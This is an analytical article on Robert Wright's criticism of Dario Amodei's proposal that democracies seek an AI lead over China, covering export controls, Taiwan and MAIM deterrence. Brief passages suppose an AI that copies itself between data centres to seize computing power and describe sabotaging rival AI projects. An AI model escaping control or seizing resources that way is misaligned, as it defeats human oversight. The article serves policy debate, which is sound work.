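# Robert Wright's critique of Dario Amodei's "entente" strategy toward China

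## Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies with superior AI

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead of its rivals in advanced AI and use its lead to make them accept its terms. The American journalist Robert Wright has argued since November 2024 that the plan makes war with China more likely and destroys the cooperation that AI safety needs.

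Amodei is a researcher who helped develop the modern large language model, the technology behind today's chatbots. He left OpenAI in 2020, and the next year he and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. According to Wright's NonZero Newsletter, the founders were disenchanted with Sam Altman's leadership of OpenAI and said their new company would take AI safety seriously.

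Wright came to AI from evolutionary psychology, religion and foreign policy. His 2000 book *Nonzero* argued that non-zero-sum games largely shape human history, and Fortune (2026) describes his newsletter and podcast as building on it. In a non-zero-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose, depending on whether they cooperate. Chess, by contrast, is zero-sum because one player's win is the other's loss.

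Wright opposed an AI cold war before Amodei wrote about one. *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (Wright, 2023) called it a recipe for apocalypse. He first discussed Amodei's strategy on 26 November 2024, when he recorded *AI and the China Question* (2024) with the podcaster Nathan Labenz. Its opening segment is titled "Anthropic's CEO comes out as a China hawk", meaning someone who sees China chiefly as a threat to contain or outcompete. In December 2025, the NonZero Newsletter's *The China Chip Rorschach Test* criticised the China hawks of the AI safety community without naming Amodei. On 18 February 2026, Wright recorded a podcast (NonZero Newsletter, 2026) with Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, which included a segment on "Dario's false dichotomies". Just after 27 February, his newsletter essay *Dario Amodei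 Isn't the Hero We Need* called the strategy "completely bonkers". His book *The God Test* was new in June 2026, and an interview about it, The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, included an attempt to put Anthropic's plan in its strongest form. On 30 July 2026, he and Elmore returned to Amodei's "China-hawkishness" in another podcast (NonZero Newsletter, 2026).

### The entente strategy

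The argument began with a strategy Amodei outlined in a few paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on what could go right with AI. Those paragraphs are in the fourth section, on peace and governance. Other sections cover curing disease, mental health, poverty and work.

The essay assumes the development of what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do remotely through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

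Amodei expects powerful AI to inherently favour better health and less poverty. He sees no strong reason to expect the same for democracy or peace, because AI can help either side of a conflict. If anything, he thinks AI favours autocrats, since it should greatly improve the propaganda and surveillance they rely on. He also lists earlier hopes that failed. Francis Fukuyama wrote thirty years ago of a final triumph of liberal democracy, US policymakers believed that free trade would liberalise China, and many people thought the internet would favour democrats. He therefore writes that people who want AI to favour individual rights will have to fight for that outcome.

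From this he concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world. He calls his proposal for getting it the "entente strategy", a name taken from the title of a then forthcoming paper from RAND, the US policy research institute. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Much of this last measure was already policy in 2024 through chip export controls, which limit what the US and its allies can sell to China in advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

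Once it has the lead, the coalition uses AI to build "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition offers to more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the programme begun under President Eisenhower through which the US shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. As more of the world accepts, the worst adversaries become isolated, until accepting the offer is better for them than holding out. They then "give up competing with democracies" in return for receiving the benefits and not having to fight a stronger enemy.

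Amodei thinks that if all of this works, democracies may be able to turn their AI superiority into a lasting advantage, and at best into an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, leaving the democracies without a rival of comparable strength.

Amodei also addresses the political struggle inside each country. He writes that democratic governments with superior AI could win the information war and could supply people under autocracies with information and AI services that their rulers lack the technical ability to block. He imagines everyone carrying a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, one of the activists who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Amodei says that propaganda would probably be unnecessary and that most of the effect would come from the free flow of information. Even so, a ruling party that accepted the bargain would have to expect pressure on its hold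 on power.

In the 2024 essay's section on peace and governance, Amodei names China only once, in the remark about free trade, and then observes that the world seems headed for a second Cold War with a "resurgent authoritarian bloc". In the entente passage he refers only to "adversaries" and "authoritarians", and he does not say that the United States should lead. Wright's summary in his NonZero Newsletter adds both points, with the US at the head of the coalition and China as the leading example of a repressive autocracy shut out of it. The additions are a fair reading of what Amodei had in mind, because he made both points himself within four months.

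Other gaps are harder to fill from Amodei's later writing. He does not say which countries count as democracies, how large a lead would be enough, or what giving up competition would involve. It could mean a halt to military AI, a halt to all frontier AI, or political reform, and a government in Beijing would weigh those demands very differently. He also does not discuss what the coalition should do if a rival acts before the lead is complete, which is where [Wright's case about war] begins.

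Amodei presents all this tentatively. He introduces the strategy as "my current guess", calls the good outcome optimistic and very difficult to achieve, and says it would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick. Near the start of the essay, he says he would like a group of experts, including some in international relations, to write a better version, using his own as a starting prompt. Wright leaves these hedges out of his summary.

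### Why Amodei wants a lead

The 2024 essay says that autocracies with AI are dangerous but offers little argument for it. Amodei argues this more fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026.

Amodei notes that dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to what these people will do. He thinks powerful AI removes those limits. A system that could read and understand all the world's electronic communications could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including those who never said so outright. Armed drones could follow every citizen. An AI agent that had known someone for years could shape that person's opinions far more effectively than any broadcaster. A population without powerful AI of its own would have little chance of overthrowing such a state, so the loss of freedom could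 be permanent.

If one country's military controlled the "country of geniuses" and nobody else had anything similar, Amodei expects the contest to resemble a war between humans and mice. Nuclear weapons might still deter an attack, but he is not confident that they would, because powerful AI might find ways to locate missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. Defences against drones, hacking and propaganda might also improve, but he thinks they would require AI of comparable strength. A country's security would therefore depend on how its AI compared with that of its rivals. The country in front may also pull further ahead, because each generation of AI can help to build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

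The case against letting an autocracy lead in AI does not by itself show that democracies need superiority, since parity might be enough. Amodei's main answer, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), is that if both the US and China have powerful AI, the balance may not last, because China could probably direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses and has a large industrial base to build on. In the 2026 essay he adds that even a stable balance could leave the world divided into spheres, with each autocracy free to repress its own people.

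The first of these answers is a conjecture, and he offers little evidence for it. The second implies more than he may want, because a coalition that was merely stronger than China would not stop repression there either. It would have to use its strength to change how China governs itself, which makes it harder to present the lead as purely defensive.

Amodei thinks a lead can end in peace partly because an adversary facing a stronger coalition that offers cures and economic growth has more to gain from joining than from fighting. In a footnote to the DeepSeek essay, he says that he wants to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance, and that everyone should share in the benefits to science, medicine and quality of life. He also believes, as he writes at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, that fairness, cooperation and autonomy tend to pull people onto the same side. On this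 view, the plan does not involve conquest, but the coalition needs enough time and security for an attractive offer to work.

### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Amodei first restated the proposal, much more bluntly, in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article published on 6 January 2025 and addressed to the incoming Trump administration. His co-author, Matt Pottinger, had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They named China as the likely winner if the US failed, and listed extending "American military pre-eminence" among the possible rewards of success. They wanted Washington to track exports of AI hardware and stop Chinese firms from using shell companies to get advanced chips in third countries. They also argued that the next four years would matter for decades because gains in AI compound. They described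 other countries as customers who would follow American rules to get better chips, and they made no offer to China.

Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at lower cost, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. Many people took this as evidence that export controls had failed. Amodei replied that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability had already been falling by roughly a factor of four a year, and that companies spend the savings on smarter models. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around a billion dollars. He estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars of trade but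 would struggle to hide a hundred billion, so well-enforced controls would decide whether both the US and China had powerful AI (a "bipolar" world) or, at least temporarily, only the US and its allies did (a "unipolar" one).

In the 2024 essay, Amodei hoped to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one but did not explain how. He suggested in a footnote that AI's ability to improve AI would matter less than people imagine, because other bottlenecks would limit its effects on the world. In the January 2025 essay, he named that same ability as the reason a short lead might last. By 2026 he was warning of a "runaway advantage" and saying that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code. This change in his view raises the stakes of being first and gives a rival that sees itself falling behind more reason for alarm.

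Anthropic took the same position on chips as Amodei. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) faulted the Biden administration for being too slow to extend America's lead in AI, and presented the choice as between democratic and authoritarian values.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* puts the Chinese Communist Party first on its list of those who might use AI to seize power. Amodei says he has no animus toward China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. He ranks the party first because China, more than any other country, combines AI ability, autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. He says that banning the sale of chips, chip-making tools and datacenters to China is perhaps the most important single step available, and he compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

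Amodei puts the democracies themselves second on the same list, and he adds limits on how they should use AI. He wants to arm them with AI for national defence, but only in ways that would not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance of their own citizens and mass propaganda entirely. He urges great caution with fully autonomous weapons, since a handful of people might otherwise command a drone army without anyone else's consent. He hopes that such limits could grow into an international taboo, with the worst abuses treated as crimes against humanity. He describes himself as sceptical of most other international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for preventing biological attacks.

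The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. That is true of chips and military strength, but none of the five defences Amodei lists against the seizure of power through AI is an offer to adversaries. The coalition of 2026 would "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, and democratic intelligence services would use AI to "disrupt and degrade" them from the inside. He also raises a stronger version of his position, that autocracy may be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. He has not withdrawn the bargain he proposed in 2024, but the later essay shows little sign of it.

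By the end of July 2026, prominent people in AI had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Wright and Elmore discussed on Wright's podcast. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, wrote that Amodei "wants to pace the frontier" and called the proposal unrealistic. Scaling quickly was one of the three ways the coalition was supposed to gain its lead. That is hard to reconcile with pacing, unless export controls hold China back so far that the coalition can slow down without losing its lead.

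## Wright's case that the proposal undermines cooperation on AI safety

Wright thinks a country could win the AI race and still be in danger, because some of the worst harms from AI would come from abroad. His argument has four premises.

1. Some AI dangers cross borders, so no government can protect its people by regulating only its own companies.
2. Each country therefore needs to know that nobody elsewhere is building certain kinds of AI, which is harder to check than nuclear arms.
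3. Checking it takes trust and a great deal of ordinary contact between countries, as well as formal inspection.
4. A declared struggle for supremacy destroys that trust and contact. It also tempts companies to skimp on safety tests and gives opponents of regulation their best argument.

He concludes that the entente strategy, by declaring such a struggle, destroys protection that even the winner would need.

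Wright held most of these views before Amodei published his proposal. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate hearing that building the most powerful AIs should require a federal licence. The next month Wright replied, in the Washington Post and his own newsletter, that domestic rules would not be enough. He wanted a change in foreign policy as large as the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union, but this time America would draw its rival into a joint effort to guide the technology. He thought the social disruption he expected within a few years was reason enough, even for readers who did not believe that AI might exterminate humanity.

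Wright brought Amodei into his argument in November 2024, in his newsletter piece "AI Surrenders to the Military-Industrial Complex". He summarised the piece that month in a conversation with Nathan Labenz, released in full as The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* Anthropic and Meta had just agreed to work with the US military, which surprised people who assumed that a safety-minded company would be dovish. Wright thought the foreign policy passage in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* should have warned them. He objected to its picture of democracies in an existential struggle with autocracies, which he considers a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also recalled that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had hoped nations would come to see AI as a shared challenge. If Sutskever was right, a race has a large downside, and Wright saw few China hawks trying to estimate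 it.

In 2026, while promoting *The God Test*, Wright described the cross-border dangers more concretely. He told Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who now works at Anthropic, that AI might help someone engineer a pandemic far worse than Covid, and that a hacking system might copy itself from one data centre to the next, seizing computing power. He called both less likely than mass job disruption but now clearly possible (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026, in *Scaling Laws*). Amodei accepts part of this premise. He is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI but makes a possible exception for biological attacks.

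The premise about verification is also sound. Satellites can photograph data centres as well as missile silos, but as Labenz pointed out, nobody outside a data centre can tell what its computers are doing. Scialabba (2026), reviewing the book for UnHerd, adds that an AI able to design a terrible bioweapon would not need the large industrial complex that a nuclear bomb does.

Wright's remedy is "organic transparency", his term for what countries learn about each other through trade, science and travel. On The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026, he gave the example of Britain and France during the Cold War. Americans were confident that neither was preparing anything hostile, partly because so many people went back and forth that somebody would have noticed.

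This is the weakest step in the argument. Britain and France were already allies, so their openness may have been a result of trust more than a cause of it. Only a few insiders might know about a secret AI project, and they would be unlikely to discuss it with visiting scientists. Adversaries can also agree to inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987 when they allowed on-site inspections of missile facilities. Much therefore depends on whether engineers can make AI easier to inspect. Labenz told Wright about proposals for chips that report their location, or that show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one. These need serious technical work, but if they succeed, hostile governments could use them to check on each other.

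### The "But China!" argument

Wright also thinks racing makes AI less safe at home. In 2024 he argued that an arms race creates a chaotic environment in which developers feel compelled to build models without adequate safety tests. His argument gained some support in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its central safety pledge. The company's chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NonZero Newsletter's *Dario Amodei isn't the hero we need*. But Anthropic's competitors include OpenAI and Google, and a thaw with Beijing would not remove the pressure from them.

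Wright's other complaint is about the slogan "But China!", which people use to answer proposals to regulate AI or slow it down. It means that the United States cannot accept any restraint that might let China win. In *But China!*, a June 2026 episode of his podcast on Chinese affairs, Kuo introduces it as the talking point that Wright thinks most likely to lead Americans astray. Wright believes that some people in Silicon Valley use it only because it is convenient, but he considers Amodei sincere. Amodei's support may make the slogan more persuasive than a cynic's would, however, because he is known for taking AI's dangers seriously.

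Labenz cited Altman as an example of how the argument spread. Altman used to say that America should not base its AI decisions on what China might do. By 2024 he was writing that the world faced a choice between AI with Western values and AI with autocratic ones. Wright was not surprised, because a company that wants government subsidies has a strong incentive to talk about China.

Supporters of a US lead can answer that it is compatible with safety rules. If chip export controls hold China back, American companies have more time for testing, and the government can require them to use that time. Events in 2026 partly support this. The Trump administration began to favour reviewing powerful models, an idea it had mocked under Biden, as Lichtenberg reported in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI* (2026). In June it was in a dispute with Anthropic over whether the company's Fable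 model was too dangerous to release. Rozenshtein said the government worried that "the Chinese or someone else" would use the model for hacking, which made fear of China a reason to restrain an American company.

Wright welcomed the change on model reviews, and he agrees that the United States and China can make some deals despite a tense relationship. He doubts that a few narrow agreements will be enough as AI grows more powerful. He may be right, but he does not say at what point they would stop being enough. His claim about domestic regulation is too strong. "But China!" is a useful argument for companies that want to avoid rules, but it does not always work, even in an administration that wants to beat China.

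### Using a lead to buy time for alignment

The best defence of racing that Wright has had to answer came from Labenz, who dislikes the race himself. In the 2026 interview, Labenz set out what he took to be Anthropic's reasoning and invited the company to correct him. On this account, alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, will be very hard, and people will probably need powerful AI to help them with it. The critical period comes when AI overtakes humans as the most intelligent thing on Earth. A developer with a comfortable lead could then slow down and take care over the handover, but one with a rival just behind it could not. Anthropic therefore races now so that it will have that lead when the critical period arrives. Labenz thought the company expected this period to last perhaps three to six months in 2028 or 2029, and he did not like the odds.

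This argument requires only that whoever is ahead be more careful than whoever is behind, so it does not depend on China being worse than any other country.

Wright replied that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, gives the country in second place a reason to attack the leader. He also thought the plan assumed too much, including that alignment would work out in time. He conceded that his own plan would also be hard to carry out, since it requires a rapprochement with China. But he thought anyone who understood how delicate the handover would be should want to slow down now, to leave more time for thought and international agreements.

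Wright's last point does not answer the argument for keeping a lead as a buffer. People who make that argument also want more time, but they doubt that their rivals will grant it. A developer that slows down alone loses its place to one that carries on. Wright wants everyone to slow down together, which would be better if it could be arranged, but he has not shown that an agreement can be reached before the technology arrives.

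The buffer argument also fits badly with the entente strategy. A developer that slows down uses up its lead, but Amodei's coalition needs to keep those same six months to maintain military superiority and, at best, make that superiority permanent. The developer would also need to be ahead of every other developer, including the American ones, and export controls on China do not slow OpenAI or Google.

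Wright pressed Anthropic on whether it had prepared for a slowdown. In 2026 the company published a paper on recursive self-improvement that said a slowdown or pause might become necessary and proposed to study what that would take. Some headlines reported this as a call for a global pause, which Wright said it was not. He asked why a company that had predicted this moment for years was only now starting to study the question. He complained to Lichtenberg that Anthropic had not spent even "a hundred dollars" on finding out. He suggested money was the reason, since Anthropic was about to go public at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. Anthropic declined to comment.

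Labenz told Wright that people had been thinking about coordination for years, including work on chips that report their activity. Many had hoped that a Democratic administration would take it up, and the work lost momentum after Trump won in 2024. Wright's charge is therefore unfair to the field as a whole, but it may be fair to Anthropic, which expected recursive self-improvement and published no plan for slowing it.

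### Wright's alternative

Wright would begin with cognitive empathy, his term for understanding how another party sees things without necessarily sharing its feelings or agreeing with it. American officials describe chip controls as a defence against what China might do with advanced AI. Many people in China, he says, believe the controls are meant to keep their country down. American policymakers need to know about this belief even if they think it is wrong, because it affects how China will respond.

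At a conference in Berkeley in November 2024, Labenz heard a former member of the national security establishment give a talk on holding China back while the US built up its advantage. When Labenz asked how he expected China to respond, the speaker admitted that he had no good answer. The most hopeful thing he could suggest was that Trump likes making deals.

Wright would next have the United States stop pressing China about its internal affairs. He calls the treatment of the Uighurs horrible, but he thinks the United States has no leverage over it and that even targeted sanctions put innocent Uighurs out of work. He wants a return to the spirit of the UN Charter, which he reads as concerned mainly with aggression across borders. His broader claim that human rights pressure basically never works is too strong. Sanctions on apartheid South Africa are the usual counterexample, although historians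 disagree about how much they contributed to ending apartheid. Wright and Amodei are also furthest apart on this issue. Amodei hopes that democracies will use AI to get information past autocratic censors and encourage opposition, while Wright would assure Beijing that America has given up trying to change its government.

He would then try to remove Taiwan as a source of crisis. In the 2024 conversation he imagined an American president asking Xi Jinping to promise not to invade Taiwan or stage confrontational military displays for the rest of the president's term. In return, the United States would stop sending Taiwan weapons, and the president would do everything possible to prevent visits like the one Nancy Pelosi made as Speaker of the House. The two leaders would also work out rules for the disputed waters around the Philippines.

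This proposal is riskier than Wright allows. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to making defensive arms available to the island, so a president who promised to stop would face opposition in Congress. If China prepared an invasion while the understanding held, Taiwan would have fewer weapons to resist it. The understanding would also end when the president left office. Wright criticises the entente strategy on this ground, arguing that a country with a new president every four years cannot be relied on to antagonise China for years and then turn generous at the decisive moment. China would have the same reason to doubt a promise about Taiwan.

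The two governments would try to settle the hardest questions about AI only once their relationship had improved. Wright imagines inspections of data centres and regular exchanges of credible data. Labenz suggested a jointly run research island in the Pacific, with its own nuclear reactor and no internet connection, but immediately saw that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret at home.

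Wright wants any resulting international body to have as little central power as possible. He prefers "global governance" to "world government" and thinks that in many cases an agreement between the US and China would be enough. He worries that a global authority could become totalitarian, with no rival state left to oppose it.

Rozenshtein objected that even the most extreme China hawks would gladly cooperate if they could, just as early Cold War strategists would gladly have got rid of nuclear weapons, but they doubt that it is possible. He said Wright needed to describe institutions that would stop either side from taking advantage of the other. Wright explained why he wanted decentralised governance. When Rozenshtein asked how the world would get there, Wright talked mostly about tribal psychology and the need to see things from other people's point of view.

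That does not answer the question, because two governments can understand each other perfectly and still be tempted to cheat if they would benefit from it and nobody would find out. Wright had given a better reply in 2024, when he said that America had not tried his approach and would have lost little if China refused. This is a good argument for talking to Beijing but a weaker one for halting arms sales to Taiwan, where the danger is that China accepts and then breaks its word.

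### Reception of *The God Test*

Several reviewers wanted more detail on how cooperation would come about. Finite Ape's review, *The God Test*, found the policy too vague and complained that the book never asks whether any of it could happen. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* doubted that political leaders would undergo the necessary moral change in time, but saw some hope because an outside threat often ends tribal fights. Wright relies on the same idea. Publishers Weekly's review, also titled *The God Test*, quotes his line that "shared trepidation" can lead to cooperation.

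The New Republic's reviewer, who strongly favours global governance, was unconvinced, writing that more than 80 years under the threat of nuclear war have made people neither wiser nor more cooperative. Scialabba considers the case for governing AI internationally a "no-brainer", but says the same was true of nuclear disarmament 60 years ago. Both are too gloomy about the nuclear record. Washington and Moscow never disarmed, but they agreed to limit testing and cut their arsenals, in large part because they feared war.

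Finite Ape gives a better reason to doubt that AI will follow the same path. Nuclear weapons are of little use in peacetime, so two countries that both give them up may be just as well off as before. AI brings profits and other benefits immediately, which gives each side a reason to keep developing it secretly after promising to stop. Wright's favourite example of cognitive empathy, Kennedy and Khrushchev's settlement of the Cuban Missile Crisis, does not address that temptation.

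The book's treatment of Amodei's essay drew less comment. Scialabba writes that Wright discusses *Machines of Loving Grace* at some length and complains that it leaves out AI's most exciting benefit, universal access to better video games and virtual reality. Bayesian Investor reports a more serious concern, that Anthropic's hostility to China might lead it to train an AI with false beliefs about Chinese behaviour. The reviewer guesses that this is not happening in training, but worries more about the company's policy advice to government.

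Other critics have reached conclusions close to Wright's. Labenz said in 2024 that trying to back China into a corner was extremely risky and might leave all of humanity the loser. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a response to Amodei's 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, uses his own warnings to argue that competition between great powers becomes "suicidally reckless" if the technology is as dangerous as its makers say. Amodei would answer that this danger is why he does not want an autocracy to develop the technology first. The disagreement is therefore over whether competition or an autocratic lead is the greater risk, and greater danger from AI does not settle that by itself.

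### US–China talks on AI in late 2026

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI without the wider reconciliation that Wright wants. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Even hawks could want dialogue for that reason, which shows that the two sides can start one without trusting each other. Wright called the renewed talks grounds for cautious hope.

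AI came up again in September during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then met in Washington for two days. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that they reached no formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The governments did agree to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

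In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side would have a channel for rapidly warning the other about a serious incident involving its models. The dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Brookings, a policy institute, scheduled a public discussion of the next steps, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), for 23 November.

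These talks count against the strongest form of Wright's argument, in which rivalry rules out cooperation, but they are still far from what he thinks safety requires. A warning line would help if a self-spreading hacking system escaped from a Chinese or American data centre and its owners chose to report it, but neither government could use the line to find out what the other was building.

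## The risk of war and the question of what China wants

Wright thinks the entente strategy could lead to war with China in two ways. It gives Beijing less reason to leave Taiwan alone, and it may tempt whichever country is losing the AI race to attack before the race ends. Both risks depend partly on what China wants, a question he thinks American hawks have barely examined.

### Taiwan's chip factories

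The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs for AI. A few years ago both China and the West bought AI chips from its factories. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2024, Wright argued that this shared dependence discouraged war, because fighting would almost certainly put the factories out of action and cut off both sides' supply. The United States might bomb them as it retreated. If China captured them intact, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could stop supporting them. Export controls have since cut China off from the best of these chips, so it has less to lose from a war.

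Wright mainly fears that China will invade Taiwan for older reasons, rather than to destroy its factories. He imagines leaders in Beijing who reconsider the drawbacks of an invasion every year. Waiting does not make it easier, because American weapons keep arriving on the island, and the factories matter less to China than they used to. He considers the logic so simple that "you can't argue with the game theory".

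An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose Beijing values taking Taiwan at 100, after allowing for the chance of failure, and values the Taiwanese chip supply it would lose by attacking at 30. War would also bring other harms, such as casualties, sanctions and the risk of nuclear escalation. China then gains from attacking only if those other harms total less than 70. If export controls leave China able to buy only ordinary chips from Taiwan, the supply it would lose might be worth just 5, and the other harms would have to exceed 95 to deter it.

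| Situation (invented values) | Gain from taking Taiwan | Gain from depriving the US of chips | China's own chip loss | Other costs needed to deter an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides buy Taiwan's advanced chips | 100 | 0 | 30 | More than 70 |
| Export controls cut China off | 100 | 0 | 5 | More than 95 |
| China is cut off and thinks the US is close to superintelligence | 100 | 40 | 5 | More than 135 |

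If the other costs are 80, the controls turn a loss of 10 into a gain of 15, and China attacks. If they are 150, China does not attack in any of the three cases. The last row reflects Wright's point, added in March 2025 in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, that stopping the United States' chip supply could itself become a reason for war once the country seems close to an AI breakthrough.

Wright is right about the direction of the effect, other things being equal, but game theory can't establish its size. He grants that a war would badly hurt China in other ways, including through heavy sanctions on an economy already in trouble. Weaker AI might also make China's armed forces less likely to win, which would lower the value of attacking. In the example, a fall from 100 to 75 would cancel the effect of the controls. Amodei's hope for military superiority depends on something like this. The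 United States would also still lose its own chips in a war, which gives it a strong reason to defend the island.

China's dependence on Taiwan has not ended as completely as the example implies. Wright wrote in 2025 that China could get the most advanced chips only through a kind of black market, though Nvidia was then legally selling it the H20, a weaker AI chip made by TSMC and designed to comply with US export controls. The controls date from 2022, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The next month the Commerce Department began to allow case-by-case review of applications.

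Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the third quarter of 2026. It has since stopped shipping them despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In November the Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, a practice Labenz had mentioned to Wright two years earlier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears the chips could reach China from there. Smuggling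 remains a concern, and senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about it on 3 December.

The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may be helping firms such as Huawei and Cambricon more than subsidies did. The article is investment commentary, and a protected market does not guarantee good factories. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, surprised American officials in 2023 by making an advanced phone chip for Huawei without ASML's best machines, but it was still well behind TSMC. Beijing wanted China to make its own chips long before 2022, so the shared dependence that Wright values might have faded anyway, though more slowly.

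Production outside Taiwan is growing too. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its newer Blackwell AI chips made there. The more chips the United States can make at home, the less China gains by knocking out Taiwan's factories. But the United States also loses less if the island falls and may be less willing to fight for it.

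How much the factories matter depends on how Chinese leaders think about an invasion, and there is little public evidence of that. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a Chinese government-backed research centre, said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, though she was not announcing government policy. She spoke before the October 2022 controls and treated the factories as something to capture, which is not how Wright expects Beijing to see them. Increased military pressure on Taiwan since 2022 would not prove Wright's case, because Nancy Pelosi's visit and Taiwan's elections also angered Beijing.

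### Attacking the leader

Wright's account of the second route to war comes largely from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the AI company Scale AI. Like Amodei, they think AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and they add that a country with superintelligence might learn to stop its enemies' missiles in flight. It could then attack without fear of retaliation.

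A rival that sees this coming has two reasons to act rather than wait. If the leading country keeps control of its AI, it can dictate terms to everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

They list what the rival might do, from mild to severe. It could spy on the project, secretly corrupt the training of a model, or launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. If those failed, it could bomb the data centre or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Burying the data centres could make construction take three to five times as long, and it would offer limited protection because hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage.

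Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that these threats could keep the peace, because no government will make a bid for AI dominance if it expects its rivals to disable it. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares attack because both would be destroyed. To keep it stable, they want the powers to agree on which acts would provoke which responses, put large data centres far from cities, and promise not to fortify them. They also want better cyberweapons, so that nobody needs to use missiles, and more American chip factories to reduce dependence on Taiwan.

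They criticize a bid for supremacy as strongly as Wright does. Discussing a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, they write that China "would not sit idle waiting to accept the US's dictates". The same objection applies to Amodei's coalition, which plans to gain military superiority and then make its offer. But they reject a voluntary pause because nobody could verify it. Wright also notes that all three support the chip restrictions he opposes.

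Wright accepts their account of the danger but doubts that MAIM would be stable. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but governments may disagree about whether an AI project or a trade restriction is a bid for dominance. He suspects that China finds the chip controls far more threatening than American officials realise. He thinks the United States is ill suited to a standoff in which each side must know what frightens the other, because it has a poor record of cognitive empathy.

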